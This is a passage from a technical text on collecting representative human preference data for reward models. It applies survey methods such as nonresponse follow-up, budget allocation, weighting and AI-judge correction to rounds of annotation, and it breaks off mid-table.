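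People reported more offenses in the new questionnaire, which asked about neighborhood problems and the police before it asked about crime. Van den Brakel and colleagues could not tell whether the earlier questions helped people remember real crimes or led them to include crimes from too long ago.

A developer can test recruitment by comparing each protocol's annotators with benchmarks for the target population. To test the screen and instructions, it can include some pairs in which one response is objectively worse, such as one containing an invented fact. If annotators catch 80% of these errors under one protocol and 60% under the other, the first is probably better at getting people to read the responses, though it may not be better for questions of taste.

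Agreement between annotators is a poor criterion by itself. Beck and colleagues point out that people who see the same AI suggestions may agree because they make the same mistakes. The reward model's accuracy has the same weakness. Schroeder and colleagues' results show that suggestions can make a model look better than it is.

A stronger test is to compare both protocols with a slower one that would be too expensive for routine use. The developer could pay 200 people from the target population to read both responses in full, check doubtful claims and confirm their choices the next day. If each person judged 20 anchor items, the group's average would have a standard error of about 1 point. The routine protocol whose results come closer to the group's is the better one.

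Some developers will object that hasty preferences are more realistic because ordinary users don't read this carefully. That argument is reasonable for a product meant to please people at first glance, but not for one that gives medical or legal advice. The developer should decide which kind of preference it wants before the test, or it may choose the protocol that favors its latest model. If the evidence doesn't clearly favor the new protocol, the developer should keep the old one, because switching always makes the rounds harder to compare.

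## Dividing a fixed budget between people, repeats and follow-up

A developer that has settled on a protocol still has to decide how to spend its money. The same $20,000 could buy more comparisons from the current annotators, new annotators, several opinions on each item, or a second attempt to reach people who ignored the first invitation. Statisticians compare such options by their mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value:

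mean squared error = variance + bias²

Rao (2000) points out in the textbook *Sampling Methodologies with Applications* that when some people don't respond, a larger sample may reduce the variance of the estimate, which is the error that comes from chance, but not its bias.

In round 1 of the three-group example, where the bias is 3.7 points, the root mean squared error is 4.6 points with 330 annotators, 3.8 with 3,300 and 3.7 with 33,000. A perfectly representative sample of about 180 people would be as accurate as the 33,000.

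Collecting more comparisons can also fail to improve a model for reasons unrelated to who is answering. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, describes adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small starting set with almost no gain in performance, whereas adding curated comparisons helped steadily. Each human comparison cost between $0.10 and $0.70, but fewer than 20 annotators supplied them all. At that price, most of the cost of representing a population comes from finding the people rather than collecting their comparisons.

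### Dividing places between groups

Suppose a developer estimates each group's preferences separately and combines them according to the groups' shares of the population. Let W be a group's share, S the standard deviation of its members' answers, c the cost of one annotator and n the number recruited. The variance of the combined result is the sum of W²S²/n over the groups. The budget goes furthest when an extra dollar would reduce this variance equally in every group, which happens when

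n is proportional to W × S / √c

A group with twice the share therefore gets twice the places, and a group whose members cost four times as much gets half the places it otherwise would. If annotators from groups A and B cost $10 each and those from group C cost $40, $20,000 would buy:

| Group | Share of population | Standard deviation | Places in proportion to share | Places under the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
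| A | 50% | 46 points | 625 | 815 |
| B | 30% | 50 points | 375 | 533 |
| C | 20% | 46 points | 250 | 163 |
| Standard error of the combined result | | | 1.33 points | 1.26 points |

The gain is modest, since allocating places in proportion to share would need 12% more money to match the formula's precision. Under the formula, group C supplies only 11% of the annotators, so the developer has to weight that group's answers up when reporting results and training the reward model. The margin of error for group C alone also widens from about 5.7 points to 7. A developer that is especially concerned about group C has good reason to keep the 250 places.

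### Following up a random fraction

When many people ignore an invitation, a developer can pursue all of them, none of them or a random sample. Hansen and Hurwitz, in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946), worked out how many cheap mail questionnaires and how many expensive follow-up interviews would give a required precision at the lowest cost. Their method has three steps:

1. Invite n people by the cheap method.
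2. Choose one in every k of the nonrespondents at random and pursue them intensively.
3. Count each follow-up answer k times, because it also represents the nonrespondents whom nobody pursued.

The American Community Survey worked in a similar way before responsive design had a name. According to *Science and survey management*, it contacted households first by mail, then by telephone, and then sent interviewers to a sample of those that had not responded.

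Let W₁ and W₂ be the shares of people who do and don't respond at first, S² the variance of answers in the whole population, and S₂² the variance among the nonrespondents. Each invitation costs c₀, each first-round answer c₁ and each follow-up c₂. If the population is large and everyone in the follow-up responds, Rao's formulas become

variance = (S² + W₂(k − 1)S₂²) / n

expected cost = n(c₀ + c₁W₁ + c₂W₂/k)

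The second term of the variance is the precision lost by pursuing only some of the nonrespondents. The best k balances this loss against the money saved:

k = √(c₂(S² − W₂S₂²) / ((c₀ + c₁W₁)S₂²))

When the two variances are equal, this simplifies to k = √(c₂W₁ / (c₀ + c₁W₁)).

Suppose that 60% of people respond at first, an invitation costs $1, a completed task costs $5 and a follow-up costs $40. Then k = √(40 × 0.6 / (1 + 5 × 0.6)) = √6, or about 2.4, so the developer should pursue about 41% of the nonrespondents. If 60% of the first respondents prefer the more cautious response but only 50% of the others do, the true figure is 56%, and $20,000 could buy any of these:

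| Plan | Invitations | First answers | Follow-up answers | Standard error | Bias | Root mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No follow-up | 5,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0.9 points | 4.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Pursue everyone | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 1.6 points | 0 | 1.6 points |
| Pursue 41% | 1,900 | 1,140 | 310 | 1.4 points | 0 | 1.4 points |

The plan without follow-up yields more than twice as many answers as the best plan, but nearly three times the error. The fraction of nonrespondents pursued matters much less than whether to follow up at all. Pursuing a half or a third of them would cost only 1% more than pursuing 41% for the same precision.

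Rao's own example has different costs ($0.50, $1 and $4), a 70% response rate and a population variance 1.8 times that of the nonrespondents. The formula gives a similar fraction, 45%. In that example, nonresponse raises the cost of a given precision from $3,000 to $4,189, even with the best follow-up plan.

Following up a sample of the nonrespondents requires a list of the people invited, so a developer whose vendor won't share one can't use this method. The follow-up should also offer something new, such as a telephone call or higher pay. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018), in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, studied the method for the US Census Bureau's 2017 Economic Census. They warn that sampling the nonrespondents without changing the procedure may do little except lower the cost, and that the added variance can cancel out any reduction in bias.

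People outside the follow-up sample sometimes answer late. The follow-up sample already represents them, so using their answers would count some people twice. Carlson (2015), in *Optimal Sampling Fractions for Two-Phase Sampling for Nonresponse in the Real World*, says that researchers can't use these answers. Thompson and colleagues found that survey managers hate throwing data away, so they kept the late answers and accepted a small bias, which they limited by drawing the follow-up sample late in collection. An annotation platform can avoid the problem by closing the invitation to everyone outside the follow-up sample.

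### When people ignore the follow-up too

Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everyone in the follow-up would respond, which is no longer realistic. Carlson shows that the best k stays the same when some people refuse, provided that c₂ is the cost per completed follow-up. In Carlson's example, 25% of a sample of 2,000 people respond by telephone, at $100 per response. Interviewers then visit nonrespondents, and half of those visited respond, at $500 per response. Visiting every nonrespondent would bring the total cost to $425,000. Starting with a larger sample and visiting about 45% of the nonrespondents gives the same precision for $379,000. Both plans have a response rate of 62.5%.

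If a developer pays $40 for each follow-up attempt and half of the attempts fail, each completed follow-up costs $80. In the earlier case, k rises to 3.5 and the developer should pursue 29% of the nonrespondents. But Carlson's weights leave people who never respond out of the estimate. If the follow-up answers must represent everyone who ignored the first invitation, each answer has to count for twice as many people. By the same reasoning, the developer should then pursue 58%, because it needs more answers to keep the weight on each one from becoming too large.

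Neither choice of weights removes bias if the people who ignore both approaches have different preferences from those who answer. Groves and Heeringa warn that adding the follow-up answers can even make the combined estimate worse. Suppose the half who answer the follow-up choose the cautious response 70% of the time and the half who never answer choose it 30% of the time. If the follow-up answers are used to represent both halves, the estimate becomes 64%, 8 points too high. Without the follow-up, it would have been 4 points too high.

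*Responsive Design Phases*, a blog post on survey methodology, contrasts Hansen and Hurwitz, who tried to minimize variance for a fixed budget, with Groves and Heeringa, who hoped that the biases of complementary phases in responsive design would cancel out. That hope is reasonable only if a developer has some evidence of whom each phase attracts, for example from benchmark questions.

### Rising payments in the Chicago survey

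The Chicago Mind and Body Survey, described earlier, combined higher payments with a sample of nonrespondents, using k = 1 for people whom interviewers thought likely to cooperate and k = 2 for the others. Its interviews lasted about two hours, and roughly 2,000 of the 3,100 took place in the first phase. At the $25 an hour and 37.5 cents a mile that Groves and Heeringa report, the average interview cost:

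| Phase | Payment to respondent | Interviewer hours | Interviewer time and travel | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $60 | 19.2 | $512 | $572 |
| 2 | $100 | 15.4 | $418 | $518 |
| 3 | $150 | 19.9 | $531 | $681 |

Groves and Heeringa put the saving in phase 2 at $45 per interview, but their rates imply about $55. Either way, the extra $40 for respondents more than paid for itself, although part of the saving came from dropping half of the difficult cases. In phase 3, staff contacted the remaining nonrespondents only once. Each interview cost $163 more than in phase 2, including $50 for the higher payment. These interviews could still be the best use of the money if they reached people whose views were missing.

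### More items, more people or more opinions per item

Preference datasets typically have one person's choice for each comparison. MultiPref has four judgments per comparison, so Kaufmann and colleagues picked one at random for each to make their training data resemble typical RLHF data.

To see what a second opinion is worth, suppose a developer wants to know how often the target population would choose the more cautious response, averaged over all the items that might come up. If it draws both people and items at random, the variance is approximately

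(spread between items)² / items + (spread between people)² / people + (remaining noise)² / judgments

Suppose that items typically differ by 20 points in how often people choose caution, people differ by 15 points, and the remaining noise is 43 points. With 10,000 judgments, the developer could choose among these designs:

| Items | Opinions per item | People | Judgments per person | Standard error |
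| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 | 20 | 500 | 3.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 2.1 points |

The number of people matters most here, followed by the number of items. Repeated opinions on the same item are the least useful way to spend the money.

Each new person also has to be found and trained. If that costs $20 and each judgment costs $0.50, the best number of judgments per person, with every judgment on a new item, is

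√((20 / 0.50) × (20² + 43²) / 15²), or about 20

Taking 100 judgments from each person would cost 1.7 times as much for the same precision, and taking 500 would cost six times as much. A reward model also needs many comparisons to learn at all, so a developer may reasonably collect more than 20 from each person. Still, the calculation shows why relying on a few prolific annotators costs more than it saves when the aim is to represent a population.

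Some experiments also support spending a fixed budget on new items rather than repeat ratings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies that ranked systems on a fixed budget. Studies with one rating per document gave more stable rankings than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used collections of emotion labels to test how well a few people's labels predict those of a whole panel. Spreading the labels over more items worked better at all 15 budgets tried, and significantly so at 14. The first extra vote on an item improved predictions about three times as much as the second. The researchers caution that these results are not a rule for every project.

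Other work instead favors collecting more responses per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations based on seven datasets to study how reliably a test would detect that one model is better than another. For a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than fewer responses on more items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also accounted for each rater's behavior across items, since someone who is strict about one conversation is probably strict about the next. On one measure, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, and from 9 to 20 for a set of toxicity ratings. The budgets needed were also larger.

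These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies had different aims. A developer needs few opinions per item to estimate an average over many items, but needs many opinions on a particular item to learn how people divide on it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish disagreement that is noise, such as two different counts of the names in a document, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experiences. They retell the story of a project that pushed so hard for agreement that its coders put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a judgment few viewers would have shared.

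A developer who collects only one opinion per item can't measure disagreement on that item. For *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), researchers trained reward models to match the division of opinion on each comparison. They had to discard most of one dataset because only a small share of its comparisons had two or more labels. Reflecting the whole target population on every item would take many annotators, and *Who and What?* (2026) acknowledges that groups with little funding can't afford this. It suggests concentrating on the items where people's backgrounds affect their answers.

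A sensible division for most developers is to collect one opinion on each ordinary comparison, from as many people as the budget allows, and at least 100 opinions on each anchor item and on a small set of contested topics. With 100 people, the standard error on a single item is still about 5 percentage points. Choosing informative comparisons can stretch the budget further, but it changes which items the data represent.

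### Cheap AI labels with a human correction

AI judges can label far more comparisons than people can, but their preferences may differ from people's. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and others introduced in *Science* in 2023, uses a small number of human labels to correct for this. *Metric Match* (2026) explains that researchers normally collect the human labels on a random subset of the data. For an average, the method works as follows:

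1. The AI judge labels every comparison.
2. People label a random subset of the same comparisons.
3. The developer calculates the average human label minus the average AI label in the subset, and adds the difference to the AI's average for all the comparisons.

Suppose an AI judge prefers the cautious response in 70% of 100,000 comparisons. In a random sample of 1,000 of them, the AI prefers it 71% of the time and people prefer it 62% of the time. The correction is −9 points, so the estimate of how often people would prefer the cautious response across all 100,000 is 61%.

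The gain from adding AI labels depends on how often the AI and a person agree on the same comparison. With 80% agreement, the standard error falls from 1.5 points with the human labels alone to 1.4, the same improvement as having 1,230 human labels instead of 1,000. With 90% agreement, it is like having about 2,560. At 73%, the rate at which the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another, the corrected estimate would be slightly less precise than one from the human labels alone. A developer can avoid that loss by giving the AI labels less weight in both the total and the correction.

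The AI's bias drops out because, on average,

AI's result + (annotators' result − AI's result) = annotators' result

The method does not remove the annotators' bias, so its estimate is unbiased for the target population only if the human-labeled comparisons are a random sample of all the comparisons and the people who label them represent that population. In round 1 of the three-group example, the estimate would converge to 59.7% instead of 56%, however good the AI judge was and however many labels it supplied.

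A developer choosing comparisons at random for human labeling can give some a higher chance than others, as long as it knows the chances and weights the results accordingly. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) sets a minimum chance of human labeling. If a developer never sent medical questions to people because the AI seemed confident about them, it would have no way to correct the AI's mistakes on them.

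Human labeling also has to continue. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that reliable conclusions require persistent human sampling, because real preferences are noisy and even a very accurate AI judge can't reproduce each person's choices. With a perfect judge, the rate of human labeling could fall toward zero. The paper's method uses the AI's labels to reduce how much human labeling is needed without losing precision. When collection runs in rounds, the developer needs new human labels to correct the AI judge in each round, because the judge may make different mistakes on the updated model's responses.

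Money spent on the AI judge mostly reduces variance. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) notes that the same judge can give different answers to the same question, and proposes using more repeat queries on the pairs where its answers vary most. Repeats average out that randomness, but they don't remove a consistent bias, such as one toward long answers. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) found that, for any fixed number of human labels, careful selection of comparisons mattered less as the number of AI labels grew.

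### Predicting costs during collection

All of these calculations need cost data, which survey organizations often don't have in enough detail. Interviewers usually report their hours by the day, while a separate system records their calls. In 2013–2014, an NSFG experiment offered some people $40 and others $60. The same interviewer might visit people from both groups on one day, and nobody had recorded how many hours were spent on each group.

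Wagner (2019), in *Estimation of Survey Cost Parameters Using Paradata*, estimated the hours from a regression. It predicted each interviewer's weekly hours from the number of days worked, areas visited and calls with each kind of result. A completed main interview added 1.38 hours, for instance, and a completed screening interview 0.24. Wagner then applied these figures to the calls made under each payment, and compared the result with a simpler method that gave every call the same 25 minutes:

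| Method | Hours per interview at $40 | Hours per interview at $60 | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same time for every call | 10.8 | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| Regression | 10.7 | 9.9 | 0.8 |

The small difference between the methods could change the decision. At the Chicago survey's $25 an hour, the simpler method implies that the extra $20 payment saves $27.50 of interviewer time, while the regression implies that it only breaks even. Wagner prefers the regression, because the higher payment changed the mix of calls, and reports a slight cost advantage for the $60 payment. But the regression gave one kind of call a negative duration, and Wagner didn't test whether the savings could be due to chance.

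Predicting the cost of an untried protocol is harder still. Wagner, West and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the Ability of Regression Modeling and Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, tested two ways of predicting interviewer hours in the NSFG. They noted that very little research had examined cost indicators for use during collection, and almost none had examined how to predict costs under alternative designs.

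The average cost per response is a poor basis for budgeting follow-up, because the last respondents are the most expensive. *International health policy survey in 11 countries*, which examines the Norwegian part of that survey, reports costs of €23.80 for each response that needed no reminder, €62.30 for each that needed three, and €87.40 for each collected by telephone. The average was about €37, so a manager who budgeted for the telephone stage at that rate would have run out of money less than halfway through.

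An annotation platform records payments and working time for each task, so a developer can easily measure the direct cost of a comparison. The costs of recruitment, screening and support are harder to assign to a protocol, because the same staff may work on several protocols in a week. A regression like Wagner's could estimate how many of their hours went to each one. A small trial of a new protocol would predict its cost better than any model fitted to the old one.

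Errors in the predicted cost do little harm to the choice of follow-up fraction, because k depends on the square root of the cost. If the $40 follow-up in the earlier example turned out to cost $80, pursuing 41% of the nonrespondents would cost only 3% more than the best plan for the same precision. The total bill would still be 62% over budget, so the developer should send the invitations in batches and check what the first follow-ups cost before committing the rest of the money.

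## Weighting and combining the rounds

When a responsive survey ends, analysts combine the data from its phases into one estimate. Each respondent starts with a weight equal to the inverse of their chance of selection, so people from a follow-up sample count for more. Analysts then adjust the weights so the respondents match the population on known traits.

Researchers also have to decide whether people from the last phase represent only those who would have agreed to take part or everyone who was left. In Cycle 6 of the NSFG, late respondents get 18% of the total weight under the first choice and 36% under the second. If 50% of early respondents and 60% of late respondents give a particular answer, the combined estimate is 51.8% under the first choice and 53.6% under the second. Researchers can't tell from the survey's own data which is closer to the truth.

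Analysts can't simply merge rounds of preference data, because each round compares different responses. If few members of a group take part in round 2, the group's round 1 judgments can't fully make up for the gap, because they don't cover the newer responses. Each round therefore needs its own weights.

### Three ways to weight annotators

Post-stratification gives each group of annotators the weight

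weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the annotators

Suppose that round 2 of the three-group example has 640 annotators:

| Group | Annotators | Share of annotators | Share of population | Weight | Prefer the blunter response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 450 | 70.3% | 50% | 0.71 | 70% |
| B | 150 | 23.4% | 30% | 1.28 | 50% |
| C | 40 | 6.3% | 20% | 3.2 | 30% |

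Without weights, 62.8% of annotators prefer the blunter response. With them, the result is 56%, the true figure. The cost is a loss of precision, because the result now leans heavily on 40 people. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For round 2, the effective size is 640² / 883, or 464. The same number of invitations in round 1 would have produced 660 annotators with an effective size of 615, because participation was more even.

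Weighting is worthwhile here because it removes a bias of 6.8 points while raising the standard error from 1.9 points to about 2.3. Analysts sometimes cap large weights to regain precision. Capping group C's weight at 2 would raise the effective sample size to 553, but it would also change the estimate to 58.1% and increase the total error.

The repair depends on the 40 recruits from group C resembling the rest of the group. If they don't, their weight of 3.2 magnifies the difference:

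| Recruits from group C who prefer the blunter response | Unweighted result | Weighted result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30%, like the whole group | 62.8% | 56% |
| 50% | 64.1% | 60% |
| 80% | 65.9% | 66% |

Weighting removes only half of the error in the second row and none of it in the third. The weights are identical in all three rows, so a developer can't tell from them which case applies.

Post-stratification also needs the population share of every group. Combining several traits creates many groups, and some will contain no annotators. Raking needs only the population totals for each trait. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators are younger and 60 have a degree, including 40 of the younger ones. In the population, 50% are younger and 40% have a degree. The analyst first scales the weights to match the population on age, then scales them again to match it on education. The second step lowers the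 younger share to 47%, so the analyst repeats both steps until the weights settle. Because raking corrects each trait separately, it can still leave a particular combination, such as older people without degrees, with the wrong share.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) starts by modeling the answers instead of weighting them. A regression estimates the preference of every small group, and the analyst averages those estimates according to the groups' population shares. The regression pulls each group's result toward what its traits predict, most strongly in groups with few respondents. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points and groups typically differ from their predictions by 10 points, the estimate for a group of n respondents gives a weight of n / (n + 25) to the group's own result and the rest to the prediction. For example, if a group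 is predicted to prefer the blunter response 60% of the time and all four of its respondents prefer it, the estimate is about 66% instead of 100%.

This makes MRP useful when there are many tiny groups, but it can understate a real difference between groups. If the model also predicted 60% for group C, the estimate from the 40 recruits would rise from 30% to about 42%. Better predictors reduce the problem, so the regression should include the traits most closely related to preferences.

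### Whether balanced recruitment still helps

If weighting can restore the right proportions, a developer may wonder why it should pay to recruit group C. *An assessment of accuracy improvement by adaptive survey design* points out that balance clearly improves an unweighted estimate. But Beaumont and colleagues raised a dispute over what balance adds when analysts will later weight by the same traits.

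Särndal and Lundquist (2014), in *Balancing the response and adjusting estimates for nonresponse bias*, tested this on the Swedish Living Conditions Survey. They took the actual respondents and created 12 alternative sets by deleting later interviews from people whose groups had already responded well. They then weighted all 13 sets to match the full sample on the same seven traits, including age, education and home ownership. Register data on three other facts gave the remaining errors, here as percentages of the full-sample figures:

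| Respondents | Response rate | Receives benefits | Income | Employed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual, unweighted | 67.4% | −9.4% | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| Actual, weighted | 67.4% | −4.6% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Best balanced, unweighted | 53.3% | −4.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Best balanced, weighted | 53.3% | −1.0% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Balance and weighting each removed some of the error, and together they removed more than either alone. The extra gain from balance was large for benefits but small for employment.

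Weighting works best when traits and answers are related in the same way among respondents as in the whole sample. Very uneven response can distort that relationship. More even response tends to distort it less, but in one of the balanced sets, weighting raised the error for employment from 0.9% to 2.5%. Särndal, Lumiste and Traat (2016), in *Reducing the response imbalance*, later showed that the variance of the remaining bias falls linearly as imbalance falls, and they checked the result in a simulation with an Estonian household survey. Better balance therefore makes a large error less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller error on any given question.

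For a developer, this is a reason to keep the reserved places for group C and to use weights for whatever shortfall remains.

### Weights in a reward model

Weights enter the training of a reward model as multipliers in its loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = −Σ wᵢ log(Pᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Pᵢ is the model's probability for the choice made in comparison i, and wᵢ is the weight of the annotator who made it. The developer can also divide each annotator's weight by the number of comparisons they supplied, so that prolific annotators don't count more than others.

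Weighting changes how strongly a reward model favors one response on many pairs, but it reverses which response the model favors only on close ones. On a pair that everyone judges, a reward model trained on round 2's unweighted data would score the blunter response 0.52 higher, which corresponds to a 62.8% chance that it is preferred. With weights, the gap falls to 0.24, or a 56% chance, so the model still favors the blunter response. In a closer pair, where 60% of group A, 40% of B and 20% of C prefer the first response, that response gets 52.8% of the unweighted choices but only 46% of the weighted ones.

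Another method is to copy the labels of under-represented annotators, which works with any training software. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) calculate post-stratification weights, multiply them by a constant, round them and repeat each label that many times. Without the constant, round 2's weights would round to 1, 1 and 3, and the result would be 59.2%. Multiplying them by 2.8 first gives 2, 4 and 9 copies and a result of 55.8%, but nearly triples the size of the dataset.

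They tested PAIR on the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment, using 12 labels for each. They imagined a population split equally between two types of people, one less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive and the other more likely, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. From simulated labels they built four datasets:

| Dataset | Labels per tweet from the less sensitive type | Labels per tweet from the more sensitive type |
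| --- | --- | --- |
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

They trained a language model five times on each dataset to classify tweets, and compared its predicted probabilities with the share of annotators who had found each tweet offensive. With the unbalanced data, the average error grew as the two types' judgments diverged. With the adjusted data, it stayed close to the error with the representative data. The models' F1 scores, which measure the accuracy of their yes-or-no verdicts, hardly differed, as one would expect if most tweets are not close calls. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss the error caused by an unrepresentative pool.

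For hate speech, where only 16.7% of the labels were positive, PAIR improved neither the probabilities nor the verdicts. There were signs, though, that it helped with tweets that 40% to 60% of the original annotators had labeled as hate speech.

The simulation also favors PAIR because the two types differed only by group, so the labels that PAIR copied were always typical of the missing people, as in the first row of the group C table. Eckman and colleagues created only one version of each dataset for each size of difference, and nobody compared pairs of responses. Copying labels also doesn't add information. By the formula for effective sample size, the 12 adjusted labels carry about as much information as 8 independent ones.

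Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) come closer to the real task in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They trained three versions of an AI model on comparisons from PRISM, using direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. The first version used all 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people, unweighted. The second weighted each person by their chance of selection in a lottery for a panel that resembled American adults on seven traits. The third used only the 5,737 comparisons from one such panel of 145 people. An AI judge compared the results using principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write.

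The weighted version beat the unweighted one 52% of the time, and the panel version beat it 61.8% of the time. Sana and colleagues conclude that collecting data from a representative sample is better than correcting it afterwards. The Swedish results also suggest this, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals the panel loss averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, so the large gap between the weighted and panel versions may come from the particular panel drawn or from training repeatedly on a small dataset. They did find that shorter training left the order unchanged. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. The weighted version also gave every person equal weight before applying the demographic weights, so even its 2-point advantage may not come from the demographic weights.

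### One function learned from few labels

A survey weight corrects an average, but a reward model has to learn a function from very few opinions on each item. Large annotation projects typically collect about three per item, according to Eckman and colleagues in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*. No weight can make one person's choice represent a population. If a member of group C is the only judge of a comparison, a weight of 3.2 makes that choice count for more but doesn't reveal what groups A and B would have chosen.

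Weighting can still work, because the reward model learns from similar items together. If random members of every group judge comparisons between blunt and gentle responses, the weighted choices average out correctly across those comparisons. This requires the groups to judge similar items. Suppose annotators choose their own topics, and group C supplies only 2% of the medical comparisons, with 75% coming from A and 23% from B. The round's overall weights would then give group C about 7% of the influence on medical questions instead of 20%. The developer should assign items at random where it can, and otherwise calculate separate weights for important topics.

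Survey researchers usually want rare cases in their true proportions, whereas machine learning practitioners often collect extra examples so that a model can learn them. A developer can do both by collecting additional comparisons from group C, or about an unusual topic, and giving them lower weights when it calculates population results. It may want to reduce their weights less in training. Testing the model on held-out comparisons, weighted to the target population and grouped by topic, would show whether that choice improves predictions.

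### Keeping, discounting or dropping old rounds

Old comparisons involve responses that the current model may no longer produce, so a developer could reasonably discard them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared three policies over four rounds, each with comparisons on 1,000 prompts:

- Train the reward model on the latest round only
- Draw a sample from all rounds, equal in size to one round
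- Combine all the comparisons from every round

Combining all the rounds worked best, and its advantage appeared by the second round. It also limited over-optimization the most, in which an AI model earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. The sample did slightly better than the latest round alone. Those two policies used equal amounts of data, so old comparisons seem to have been about as useful as new ones, and combining all the rounds probably helped mainly by providing more data. For most of the methods tested, gains shrank after the third round.

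However, Wolf and colleagues used no human annotators. A larger, fixed reward model made every choice. The models were also small, with 410 million parameters for the AI model and 70 or 160 million for the reward models. The experiment therefore supports keeping comparisons of old responses when the judges stay the same, but it doesn't show whether to keep them when the judges or their opinions change.

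*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) discounts older comparisons to account for changing opinions. It multiplies each comparison's loss by γ raised to the power of the comparison's age, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.8, four successive rounds get weights of 0.51, 0.64, 0.8 and 1, from oldest to newest. In simulations where preferences changed, for example because the reward model supplying the labels was switched, discounting did better than methods that ignored time, and it did as well as the standard method when preferences stayed the same.

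Discounting earlier rounds works if the newest data are the closest to what the developer wants. In the three-group example, the newest data are the furthest from it because participation became less even across the groups, so discounting round 1 would increase the error. The developer should first weight each round to the target population, then use the reference sample to decide whether opinion has changed enough to justify discounting earlier rounds.

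Weighting the rounds separately costs little. Rounds 1 and 2 together have 1,300 annotators and an effective size of 1,062 with separate weights, compared with 1,111 if the developer calculates one set of weights for both. The following rules are a reasonable starting point:

| What changed between rounds | What to do with the older comparisons |
| --- | --- |
| Only the responses | Keep them all |
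| The mix of annotators | Weight each round to the target population, then combine |
| The protocol | Combine if the break is small; otherwise train with and without the old data and compare |
| Opinion, according to the reference sample | Discount or drop comparisons on the topics affected |
| The facts, so that a preferred answer is now wrong | Drop or relabel those comparisons |

To compare policies, the developer should test each policy's reward model on held-out comparisons from the latest round, weighted to match the target population. Without the weights, the test would favor the policy whose reward model best predicts the current annotators' choices.

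### Weighting and legitimate disagreement

Even perfect weights can produce a model that many people dislike. In the three-group example, a correctly weighted reward model scores the blunter response higher because 56% of the population prefers it. An AI model trained to maximize that score may become blunt with everyone, including the 70% of group C who prefer the gentler response. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, by Eckman and colleagues, gives the more serious example of a heterosexual majority that may rate anti-gay tweets as safe although the tweets harm gay people. More accurate weights would only make the results reflect that majority's view more closely.

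This objection is correct about a single score, but the problem comes from how the developer uses the weighted data. The developer can use the same weights to train a model to predict that opinion is divided 56 to 44, and the AI model could then ask which style a user prefers or choose a response that both sides accept. The developer can also estimate each group's preferences separately and reject any response that one group finds unacceptable. Weights are still useful within each group, for instance if the members of group C who joined are younger than those who did not.

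Models can also adjust for individual annotators. *PEBS* (2026) starts with one reward model trained on PRISM, which predicted 64% of choices by people outside its training data, and then calibrates the model's scores for each annotator. Like MRP, it uses shrinkage, which keeps a few odd choices from dominating a person's estimate. Some of the choices that the shared model missed must reflect inconsistency rather than lasting differences in taste, so calibrating for each annotator can't correct all of the errors.

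Group models need more data than an average does. With only 40 annotators, the margin of error for group C's preference on one item is about 14 points, too wide to show whether the group objects to a particular response. Developers also have to store personal traits with people's choices, which creates a privacy risk. They may also treat everyone in a group as alike. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values, so groups based on attitudes may work better here, as they may for reserved places.

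## How the model and the annotators change the data from round to round

In preference data collection, unlike in a household survey, early answers affect what later annotators are asked. Those answers train the model that writes the next responses, and sometimes help software choose which responses people compare. Weights can correct for who answered, but not for which responses they had to choose from. Annotators who stay for several rounds also change as they work. Even a perfectly representative pool could therefore produce data that reflect the target population less well each round.

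### How a small majority can crowd out other responses

In the three-group example, 56% of the population prefers the blunter response, so a correctly weighted reward model scores it 0.24 higher. When developers train an AI model on such scores, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behavior. If β is the strength of that penalty, the model with the best total has

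new odds of a blunt response = old odds × e^(0.24/β)

Suppose half of the original model's responses are blunt, β is 0.1, and each round's training starts from the last round's model. The odds then grow about 11-fold each round:

| Round | Blunt responses | Pairs with one blunt and one gentle response |
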